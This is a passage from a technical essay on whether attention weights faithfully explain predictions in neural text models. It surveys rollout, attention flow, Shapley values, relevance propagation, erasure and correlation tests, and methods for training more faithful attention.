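In the last layer, rollout and flow both agree with the tests better than raw weights do. But the raw weights of the first layer, where the labels are accurate, do about as well as rollout through all six layers. Abnar and Zuidema don't discuss this. A second test used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. Its last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

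Flow also requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 16, and *AtMan* (2023) rules out the method for large language models for this reason. Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to regression models, but interprets the result only as propagation through attention, not as an exact description of how the model's vectors develop.

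### Flows and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has a theoretical guarantee that raw weights lack. The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the rise in the payoff on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

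$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \big] ,$$

where $v(S)$ is the payoff of a group $S$, and $P_i$ is the group of players who joined before $i$. It is the only way to divide the full payoff that gives nothing to a player who never changes it, treats players with equal effects equally, and adds up across games.

When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players are tokens. Suppose a review contains "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone is enough for a negative verdict. Removing just one leaves the verdict unchanged, so both have a leave-one-out importance of zero. With a payoff of 1 for a negative verdict, their Shapley values are one half each.

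Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that each token's flow is its Shapley value if the players are the tokens of one layer and the payoff is the total flow. Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object that tokens can compete for the same capacity further along.

The two-token example shows the problem. The first token alone can achieve a flow of 0.75, the second alone 0.95, and both together only 1, because the final vector's weights sum to 1. The Shapley values are

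$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(0.75 + 0.05) = 0.40, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\,(0.95 + 0.25) = 0.60 ,$$

and neither equals the token's flow. Calculating one joint flow for both tokens does not help, because the network can split the total of 1 in many ways. The first token's part can be anything from 0.05 to 0.75.

Metzger and colleagues instead define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows, which makes the flows Shapley values. They call this result trivial. Any numbers are Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' numbers. That includes raw attention weights and leave-one-out scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky believed they had ruled out as Shapley values.

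The guarantee is therefore only as informative as the payoff, which here comes from the attention weights instead of the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that total flow does not reflect whether the model is right, but they think it reflects the model's confidence. It can't do so for a single final vector, because the total is then 1 for every text. Rollout is itself a valid flow with a total of 1, and no flow can have a larger total.

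### Adding gradients to rollout

Rollout gives the same map whichever answer it is meant to explain. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the answer. They first pass a relevance score back from the chosen answer to each attention weight, using rules described below. They multiply this relevance $\rho$ by the gradient $\nabla W$ of the answer's score with respect to the weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. Then they continue as in rollout:

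$$\bar A = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}} \big( \nabla W \odot \rho \big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_1 .$$

To compare methods, they removed from 10% up to 90% of the pixels in each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard data set of labelled photographs, and recorded a vision transformer's accuracy at each level. Removing the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and removing the least relevant first should preserve it.

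| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance and gradient, last layer | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Relevance and gradient, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Relevance and gradients greatly improve the last layer's map, while multiplying across the layers adds only one or two points. Rollout comes closer to the new method than I would expect, given that it uses neither relevance nor gradients. Chefer and colleagues also report that their maps match object outlines and the passages people marked in film reviews, but such agreement is evidence of plausibility.

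A few months later, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) simplified the method by replacing the relevance with the weight itself. The resulting score, weight times gradient, is the one that identified the sign of a token's effect so well in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The gradient accounts for the values and everything after the layer, including the later feed-forward layers. But the method sets negative products to zero, which discards the evidence against the answer. Liu and colleagues also found that almost every explanation method got the sign wrong more often as they added layers to a model, so a good result on a shallow classifier may not carry over to a deep one.

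### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a share. Ideally, the shares in each layer add up to the original score, a property called conservation. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i M_{ji} x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

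$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{M_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Activation functions in the feed-forward layers act on one number at a time, so they pass its relevance on unchanged.

Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities, weights and values, that both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that the simpler method of multiplying gradients by inputs does not conserve relevance through an attention head. The paper's alternative, which later work calls CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. In the worked example, the three values receive 0.90, 4.89 and 19.96, the amounts their tokens add to the output of 25.75. The queries and keys receive no relevance, even though they determine the weights.

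Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, credit the queries and keys too. They divide the relevance of each product equally between weight and value, and then pass the weights' part back through the softmax. If $\rho_i$ is the relevance of weight $w_i$, the score $s_i$ behind it receives

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( \rho_i - w_i \sum_j \rho_j \Big) .$$

In the worked example, the weights and the values each receive 12.88. The scores 0, 1 and 2 then receive 0, −0.70 and 2.83, which add up to 2.12. The other 10.75 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this term by arguing that a softmax returns equal weights even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores.

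The loss is large in a full model. In *HiLRP*'s (2026) test on vision transformers, AttnLRP retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% when the weights were held fixed. The paper calls AttnLRP's result a contrast-enhanced heuristic, although AttnLRP's maps located objects better on one model. Conserving relevance makes the shares add up but doesn't ensure that each token gets the right share.

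| Method | Values | Residual connections | Feed-forward layers | Negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one layer | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Rollout and flow | Left out | Fixed at one half | Left out | Left out |
| Rollout with gradients | Through the gradient | Identity matrix | Through the gradient | Set to zero |
| CP-LRP | Included | Included | Included | Included |
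| AttnLRP | Included | Included | Included | Included |

Leaving out the feed-forward layers matters because researchers have found factual knowledge stored there, as Achtibat and colleagues note. Early implementations of LRP for Transformers also skipped these layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). *Revisiting LRP* notes that existing versions give no relevance to the positional encoding, which also breaks conservation.

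### Comparisons on current language models

In recent tests on language models, raw attention does better than its omissions suggest, and rollout does worse. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They first replaced the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. They then measured it again, keeping only the highest-ranked tokens. If a method ranks tokens well, the probability should fall in the first test and stay high in the second. The table shows the second result minus the first, summarised over different numbers of tokens, for completing facts (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb). Higher scores are better.

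| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

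The mean attention of the last token scores higher on every data set than all three gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The new method by Jantsch and colleagues scores highest on every data set. It sends the output vector of the correct word backwards through the values, queries, keys and feed-forward layers. It treats the softmax the same way as AttnLRP, which the comparison does not include.

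Rollout scores below a random order on Known 1000. Attention sinks are probably part of the reason. Suppose every token gives 80% of its weight to the first token. After averaging with the identity matrix, 40% of the other tokens' remaining score moves to the first token in each layer. None of it returns, because the first token can attend only to itself. After ten layers, all the other tokens together have 0.6% of the score, and after 32 layers they have less than a millionth. The test on Known 1000 excluded special tokens such as the start marker, so the sink's own high rank can't be the cause, but the other words are still ranked by their shares of that tiny remainder. Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that masking would bias both their methods towards early tokens, and advised correcting for it.

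Rollout also does badly in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which tests explanations of models trained on gene activity by masking the genes that the explanations rank highly. Rollout is close to zero on two of the paper's three faithfulness scores (0.017 and −0.002), while AttnLRP reaches 1.283 and 0.945.

The choice between AttnLRP and fixed weights seems to matter less. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared the two on 60 cases where language models failed a task and found they performed about equally. It describes plain gradients as less faithful, partly because LRP assigned more importance to words such as "not allowed" that stated the rule the model had broken. A person would pick those words too, so this part of the argument is again about plausibility.

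The ranking of methods depends on the test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined an earlier test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. On film reviews, random scores preserved the prediction better (0.132) than last-layer attention (0.052), but the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 17 with attention. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that the expected number of words kept is the same for every method, and compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B across five data sets. The table gives the averages for the two models, where higher is better.

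| Test | Random | Attention, last layer | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping important words preserves the output | 0.43 and 0.37 | 0.49 and 0.46 | 0.51 and 0.47 |
| Removing important words changes the output | 0.78 and 0.50 | 0.77 and 0.51 | 0.92 and 0.52 |

Last-layer attention is nearly as good as the best method at finding words that preserve the output, but on average no better than random scores at finding words whose removal changes it. In the first pair of removal averages, attention trails random scores only because of one data set of yes-or-no questions, where attention reached 1.57 and random scores reached 1.89. Without that data set, attention leads 0.57 to 0.50 on the same model. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan do not determine whether the models need that much context for these tasks or whether the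 methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

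## Do the weights rank inputs by their effect?

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute have a single attention layer, so there is no need to trace influence through many layers. If their attention weights are faithful explanations, the words with the largest weights should also affect the prediction most. Jain and Wallace tested this by comparing the ranking of words by weight with their ranking by effect. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a weaker version of the claim by erasing the vectors that the attention layer averages.

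### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out importance

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven classification tasks, with texts ranging from single sentences of film reviews (SST) to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. They also trained models on question answering and on SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of their models had a recurrent encoder. For comparison, they built an *averaging encoder*, which transforms each word's vector separately, so no vector contains information about other words.

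For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight and used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the rankings by gradient importance and by leave-one-out importance. The table gives the average tau for each task, with separate averages for each class in two-class tasks.

| Data set | Average length | Recurrent, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out | Averaging, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
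| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| CNN (question answering) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.40 means that two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. At 0.08 the share is 54%, barely better than chance, and at 0.81 it is about 90%. The correlation was statistically significant in every anemia summary, but in texts that long even a weak correlation is significant.

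The very low figures for 20 Newsgroups, where the model separates baseball posts from hockey posts, may exaggerate the disagreement. A post of average length has 6,555 pairs of words, and only 560 include any of the top five words. If attention and gradients agreed perfectly on the top five and ordered the other 110 words at random, tau would be about 0.09. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues consider tau misleading for this reason in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020). They use the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the few large scores, and report 0.72 for a similar model on the same task.

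Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau. They reply that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance, yet these two agree with each other better than either does with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, with the exception of SNLI. This suggests that the order of the less important words isn't pure noise. But Jain and Wallace don't rule out the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words, which are the ones a reader of a heat map notices.

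### Mixing in the encoder

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weak correlations, because every vector it produces can contain information from the whole text. The gradient makes this precise. With the attention weights held fixed, the score behind the prediction is $\theta \cdot \sum_t w_t h_t$, and its gradient with respect to the vector $x_i$ of word $i$ is

$$\sum_t w_t \, \Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i}\Big)^{\!\top} \theta .$$

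This sum runs over all positions in a recurrent model, so a word with a tiny weight can still have a large gradient through its neighbours. Only the term for the word's own position remains in the averaging model.

Suppose the three vectors in the worked example, with weights 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, are mixtures of three words. The first vector contains only the first word, the second contains equal parts of the first and second words, and the third is 60% the first word and 20% each of the others. The words' shares of the final average are then 0.611, 0.255 and 0.133. The third word is darkest in the heat map but contributes least, and tau between the weights and the shares is −1.

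The averaging encoder's high correlation with gradients follows partly from the formula, because the only remaining term contains $w_i$ as a factor, as in the classifier of Lopardo and colleagues. Leave-one-out importance is a fairer test, because the model recomputes the weights after each removal. The averaging encoder's correlation is still higher on that test, by about 0.375 on average. Meister and colleagues' results for recurrent models also fit this account, since the softmax weights agreed much better with gradients with respect to the encoder's vectors than with gradients with respect to the words.

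### Erasing the attended vectors

Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect, not how the encoder combines words into those vectors. They trained 24 classifiers with five or ten classes on questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Half of the models applied attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the other half applied it once to all the words. Eight models had recurrent encoders, eight had convolutional encoders, and eight had no encoder. In the convolutional encoders, each vector drew only on its own word and the two nearest words on either side.

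They first set the largest weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the model again. The deletion formula given earlier gives the resulting change in the layer's output. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. For the recurrent models that attend to sentences, in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, zeroing the largest weight changed the predicted class but zeroing the random one did not. On Yahoo Answers, the reverse happened in only 1.3% of documents.

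The largest weight is therefore a better guide to an input's effect than a random choice. However, in 84.2% to 89.6% of documents neither removal changed the class, even though these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. Even where the top weight exceeded the randomly chosen one by 0.4, the two removals often changed the predicted probabilities by nearly the same amount. One likely reason is that documents contain redundant evidence. If several sentences in a question are clearly about sport, the model can still choose the right topic after any one of them is removed.

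Serrano and Smith therefore removed vectors one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should get there with few removals. They compared four rankings:

- the attention weights;
- a random order;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- the weight multiplied by this gradient.

Ranking inputs by attention weight often required fewer removals than a random order but more than ranking them by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking gave a smaller set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient usually did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

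Attention weights have no sign, which can explain some of this difference. Suppose the values in the worked example are 2, 8 and −1, and the model predicts "positive" when the output is above zero. The output is 1.47. The third token has the largest weight but counts against the prediction, so removing it raises the output to 6.39. Removing the second token as well leaves an output of 2, which is still positive. The gradient with respect to each weight is the token's value here, so the gradient ranking puts the second token first. Removing only that token lowers the output to −0.64 and changes the prediction. Serrano and Smith's test favours rankings that depend on the predicted class, and a ranking by attention weight does not.

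When only one vector was removed, removing the one with the largest attention weight changed the class more often than removing the one with the largest gradient in 14 of the 24 models. The advantage of ranking by gradient came from texts that needed several removals before the class changed. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient beat ranking by attention weight in all 24 models, even with a single removal.

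The encoder mattered here too. In recurrent models that attend to all the words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large part of the text's vectors before the predicted class changed, so even a perfect ranking might be too long to serve as an explanation. They needed far fewer removals with convolutional encoders, and fewer still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention generally ranked the vectors at least as well as gradients did. Random orders also did better in those models, which means their decisions were easier to change in general.

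### Agreement as a standard

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out importance as the truth about a model, and they concede that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. The choice of measure also matters. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish *sensitivity*, which is how much a change in an input would change the output, from *saliency*, which is how much the input contributes to the output. If the output is $5a + b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 3$, it is more sensitive to $a$, but $b$ contributes six times as much. Plain gradients measure sensitivity, and multiplying them by the input measures saliency. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure captures saliency, because they differentiate with respect to the entry that marks a word as present, which multiplies the gradient by the word's vector.

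Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked in *Order in the Court* whether explanation methods agree well enough for any of them to serve as a standard. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other methods with each other and with attention on five classification tasks. One model was a recurrent classifier like Jain and Wallace's, and the other was DistilBERT, for which they used attention rollout.

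| Average tau | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the other methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by agreement between methods. If agreement were a valid test, at most one of their methods could be close to a correct explanation of DistilBERT. They also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. When two words together make a contradiction, neither is clearly more important, so two faithful methods may rank them differently.

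The table supports them for DistilBERT, where the other methods agree with attention slightly more than with each other, so a low correlation with any one method can't count against attention in particular. Jain and Wallace's comparison holds up better for the recurrent model, where attention is the outlier: the other methods agree with each other more than twice as well as they agree with attention. This doesn't show that attention is wrong, because methods that work in similar ways can share the same mistakes.

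### Inputs the model never saw

Erasure tests an explanation against the model itself, but the texts it creates may be unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova point out that the predicted probability may then fall because the input is odd, even if the missing word was unimportant. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to avoid a similar problem, since otherwise the average would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. Rescaling does not remove traces of the erased word from the other vectors, so their test provides little evidence about the word itself.

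*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs about its own model, uses a stricter definition of faithfulness that both gradients and erasure can fail. The first condition is that an explanation must predict the effects of interventions. Gradients can fail it because they describe the effects of tiny changes, and removing a word is a large change. The second condition is that training must have prepared the model for the intervention, and erasure can fail it. Guide Labs meets this condition by training the model on texts with masked tokens, so masking a word gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

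Jain and Wallace trained their classifiers on complete texts, so some of the leave-one-out scores may reflect how unusual the shortened text is. The first condition also requires more than a good ranking. In the worked example, an explanation would have to predict that deleting the third token lowers the output by 8.44. That drop can't be calculated from the token's weight of 0.665 without also knowing the output and the token's value.

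### Differences between tasks

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the critics had generalized from text classification, where models hardly need attention. The team trained models both with learned attention weights and with all weights equal. The table shows accuracy in percent, or BLEU for translation.

| Data set | Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
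|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Classify a sentence | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| IMDb | Classify a film review | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| SNLI | Compare two sentences | 75.7 | 33.9 |
| MultiNLI | Compare two sentences | 61.1 | 34.5 |
| CNN | Answer a question about an article | 63.4 | 32.6 |
| Multi30k | Translate English into German | 31.3 | 20.9 |

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the query. In their single-text classifiers, the query is a fixed learned vector, so a token's score depends only on that token's vector. They call this a *gating unit*, a filter that lets some vectors through and holds others back, and conclude that its weights do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. In the other tasks, the query comes from a second text or from the translation so far.

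The conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison with a gate. A gate that blocks one word and passes another still determines what reaches the output, so we would want to know which words it passed. A model with equal weights does nearly as well, which shows that the task can be solved without attention, but a model with learned weights may still rely on them.

Another, simpler reason for the large drops on the two sentence-comparison tasks is that the second sentence affects these models' predictions only through the query, so equal weights remove its influence completely. The resulting accuracies, 33.9% and 34.5%, are close to what guessing among three answers would give. Neely and colleagues trained a recurrent model for SNLI that passes averages of both sentences to the output layer. Its accuracy was 80.7% with learned weights and 80.4% with equal ones. How much accuracy depends on learned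 weights therefore varies with the model's design as well as the task.

Even when a model needs attention, its weights may not rank the words well by their effect. Jain and Wallace's SNLI model computes its query from the second sentence in the same way, yet the tau between its weights and the gradients was between 0.36 and 0.42, about the same as for film reviews. On the question-answering tasks, tau was lower, between 0.17 and 0.30. But Vashishth and colleagues found that removing the top-weighted word changed the output much more in tasks with two texts than in tasks with one. So the largest weight may be more informative in tasks with two texts, even if the full ranking is not.

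They also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. People said yes for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of questions about bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories. One review called a film great but added that it was "too bad" that people could not get it on home video. The largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad", which include evidence for both a positive and a negative verdict. People's judgements of relevance measure how plausible the weights are as explanations, and the weights did well on this measure even in the task where Vashishth and colleagues consider them uninformative.

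### Saliency methods as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should repair attention as an explanation when other methods exist for that purpose. They note that papers in the dispute often share the goal, stated or not, of finding the words that mattered most to a prediction. The intended user is often unstated but is typically the model's developer. For this goal and user, they recommend methods based on gradients, relevance propagation or erasure. These generally follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when those researchers could use the gradients directly.

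They consider convenience a weak argument for attention, because computing a gradient is also fast. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, while reading the weights takes only the forward pass. They also cite a study of translation, the task that made attention plots popular, in which saliency methods aligned words better than attention did.

They still consider attention worth studying as part of how a model works, and attention trained on human annotations has helped people complete a task faster. They consider a list of word scores an explanation only in a narrow sense, because it can't show how words act together.

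The argument is strong for recurrent classifiers, but a method designed to measure importance doesn't necessarily measure it better than attention does. In the tests by Jantsch and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mean attention of the last token ranked words better than all three gradient methods. A developer who follows the advice also has to choose among saliency methods, which barely agree on DistilBERT. Bastings and Filippova don't recommend a specific one.

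### Training for more faithful weights

If mixing in the encoder is the problem, training can try to reduce it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, observe that a classifier has no reason to keep information about each word once it has worked out the class. The output of their recurrent model is, before the final conversion to a probability, a weighted average of the scores that the individual vectors would produce alone:

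$$\theta \cdot \sum_t w_t h_t + b = \sum_t w_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t + b) .$$

In one plotted film review, most of the vectors, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability on their own as the whole sentence did. When all the vectors give the same prediction, the weights have little effect on the prediction for the sentence.

One of their remedies, *tying*, adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between each encoder vector $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of its word:

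$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|h_t - e_t\|^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version also trains the encoder to fill in masked words. On SST, tying lowered the average probability from single vectors from 0.71 to 0.59, where 0.5 would be undecided. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 84.2 to 83.5. On AG News the average probability fell from 0.89 to 0.62. The predictions also became more sensitive to shuffled weights. A measure of the information that each vector keeps about its word roughly doubled on both data sets. In the standard model that measure was lowest on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations, and highest on the anemia summaries.

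Tutek and Šnajder say their method is by no means foolproof. They define decision-relevant words as those a human reader would choose, so their test of faithfulness also measures plausibility. They did not compare the weights with the effect of removing each word, so their evidence that the weights became more faithful is indirect.

Mohankumar and colleagues used *conicity* to measure how similar the encoder's vectors are. Conicity is the average cosine between each vector and their mean, and it is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. In ordinary recurrent models, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions. They added conicity to the training loss, which reduced it to between 0.04 and 0.24. The table shows the effect on accuracy and on the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients.

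| Data set | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, diverse vectors | Correlation, standard | Correlation, diverse vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8% | 80.0% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 95.4% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Amazon | 93.7% | 92.9% | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Quora (paraphrases) | 78.7% | 78.4% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | 78.2% | 77.0% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| CNN | 63.1% | 58.2% | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in most cases, but not on SNLI, and the CNN model lost almost five points of accuracy. On several data sets, erasing vectors in order of attention weight also changed the prediction sooner than before. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. People preferred the new heat maps in 72% of Yelp reviews and 62% of SNLI pairs, which again is evidence of plausibility. Low conicity alone would not guarantee correct labels on a heat map, because vectors can differ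 from one another without representing their own words.

Both methods were designed for recurrent networks. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, proposed one that works with any encoder. The model learns a score $s_i$ for each word in its vocabulary, which is the same in every context, and averages $w_i s_i h_i$ instead of $w_i h_i$. Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words from the text in order of importance and recorded the share they had to remove before the predicted class changed. A smaller share means the ranking better identifies the words that the prediction depends on.

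| Encoder | Weight, standard | Weight, with word scores | Weight × gradient, standard | Weight × gradient, with word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% | 46% | 52% | 29% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 56% | 48% | 44% | 20% |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 57% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| Convolutional | 45% | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| Each word separately | 41% | 43% | 17% | 15% |

In the standard models, BERT and the recurrent encoders need the most removals and the encoder that processes each word separately needs the fewest, as expected from the account of mixing. Using the word scores improves the ranking by weight only modestly, and only for BERT and the recurrent encoders. Multiplying each weight by its gradient improves the ranking more. This may be because, in the formula, the gradient with respect to $w_i$ contains the word score $s_i$, which a heat map of the weights leaves out.

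Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that weight times gradient in their new models beats Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and word removal in 40 of 50 cases. But they applied those three methods to the standard models. The advantage may arise because the new models change their predictions more easily, as the three methods also usually needed fewer removals on the new models.

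## Can the weights be replaced without changing the prediction?

Weak correlation with other measures of importance was only half of the case against attention. For the other half, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights in trained classifiers and checked whether the predictions changed. Their argument has four steps:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, moving the weight to very different words should change the prediction.
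2. For many texts, it doesn't.
3. A heat map of the new weights would then explain the prediction as well as the original one, while highlighting other words.
4. So we can't conclude that the model made its prediction because it attended to the original words.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review containing "what a waste of time". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and puts a large weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasise "was" and still produce 0.01. They write that "waste" and "was" "cannot simultaneously be responsible".

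This last remark treats the encoder's vectors as if they were words. Each vector mixes information from several words, so "waste" could be responsible for the prediction under both sets of weights. The film review is therefore at least as much evidence against labelling vectors with words as against reading the weights as explanations.

### Shuffled weights

In the simpler of their two experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors fixed and randomly shuffled the weights among positions. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change in the prediction, measured by total variation distance (TVD). For the film review, the median was 0.006. In every data set, they found texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling still changed the prediction little.

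How much shuffling the weights can change the output depends on the vectors. In the worked example, with values 10, 20 and 30, the six possible orders of the weights give outputs from 14.25 to 25.75. If the values were 25, 26 and 26, every order would give an output between 25.34 and 25.91. Shuffling also has little effect in a classifier when most of the encoder's vectors would give nearly the same prediction on their own, as in the review that Tutek and Šnajder plotted. For such a text, Jain and Wallace are right that the weights explain little, but the reason is that the encoder has already spread the information behind the prediction over all the positions.

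The clearest exception was recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When the model had found diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate the disease very reliably, and that the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight. When the model had not found diabetes, shuffling had much less effect, which makes sense if no particular words indicate its absence.

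### A search for distant weights

Random shuffling might miss the most different weights, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. For a text with weights $w$ and prediction $\hat y$, they looked for $k$ alternatives $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(k)}$ that solve

$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big(w^{(i)}, w\big) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(w^{(i)}, w^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y^{(i)}, \hat y\big) \le \epsilon .$$

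The first sum increases as the alternatives move further from the original weights, and the second increases as they move further from each other. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. In practice, Jain and Wallace penalised violations of the limit heavily during the search, then counted only the alternatives that stayed within it.

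For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69, so almost all the weight had moved to other positions. Texts in which one word dominated were only slightly harder to manipulate. The diabetes task was again the exception, because the JSD was much smaller for patients the model had recognised as diabetic.

A limit of 0.01 on the change in probability is stricter for undecided predictions than for confident ones, because the sigmoid function that converts the classifier's score into a probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. For a text with a probability of 0.5, the score can move by only 0.04. For the film review, with a probability of 0.01, the score can rise by 0.70 or fall by any amount, because the probability cannot drop by more than 0.01. If every vector in a review would give a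 probability below 0.02 on its own, then every set of weights passes the test. Some of the search's success must therefore come from confident predictions.

### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but rejected the replacement experiments, for two reasons. The first is that the model computes attention weights with a component trained together with the encoder and the output layer. The same component has to serve every text, so the weights cannot be set freely for each one. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights for each text separately, without showing that a single trained model could produce them all. They also concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

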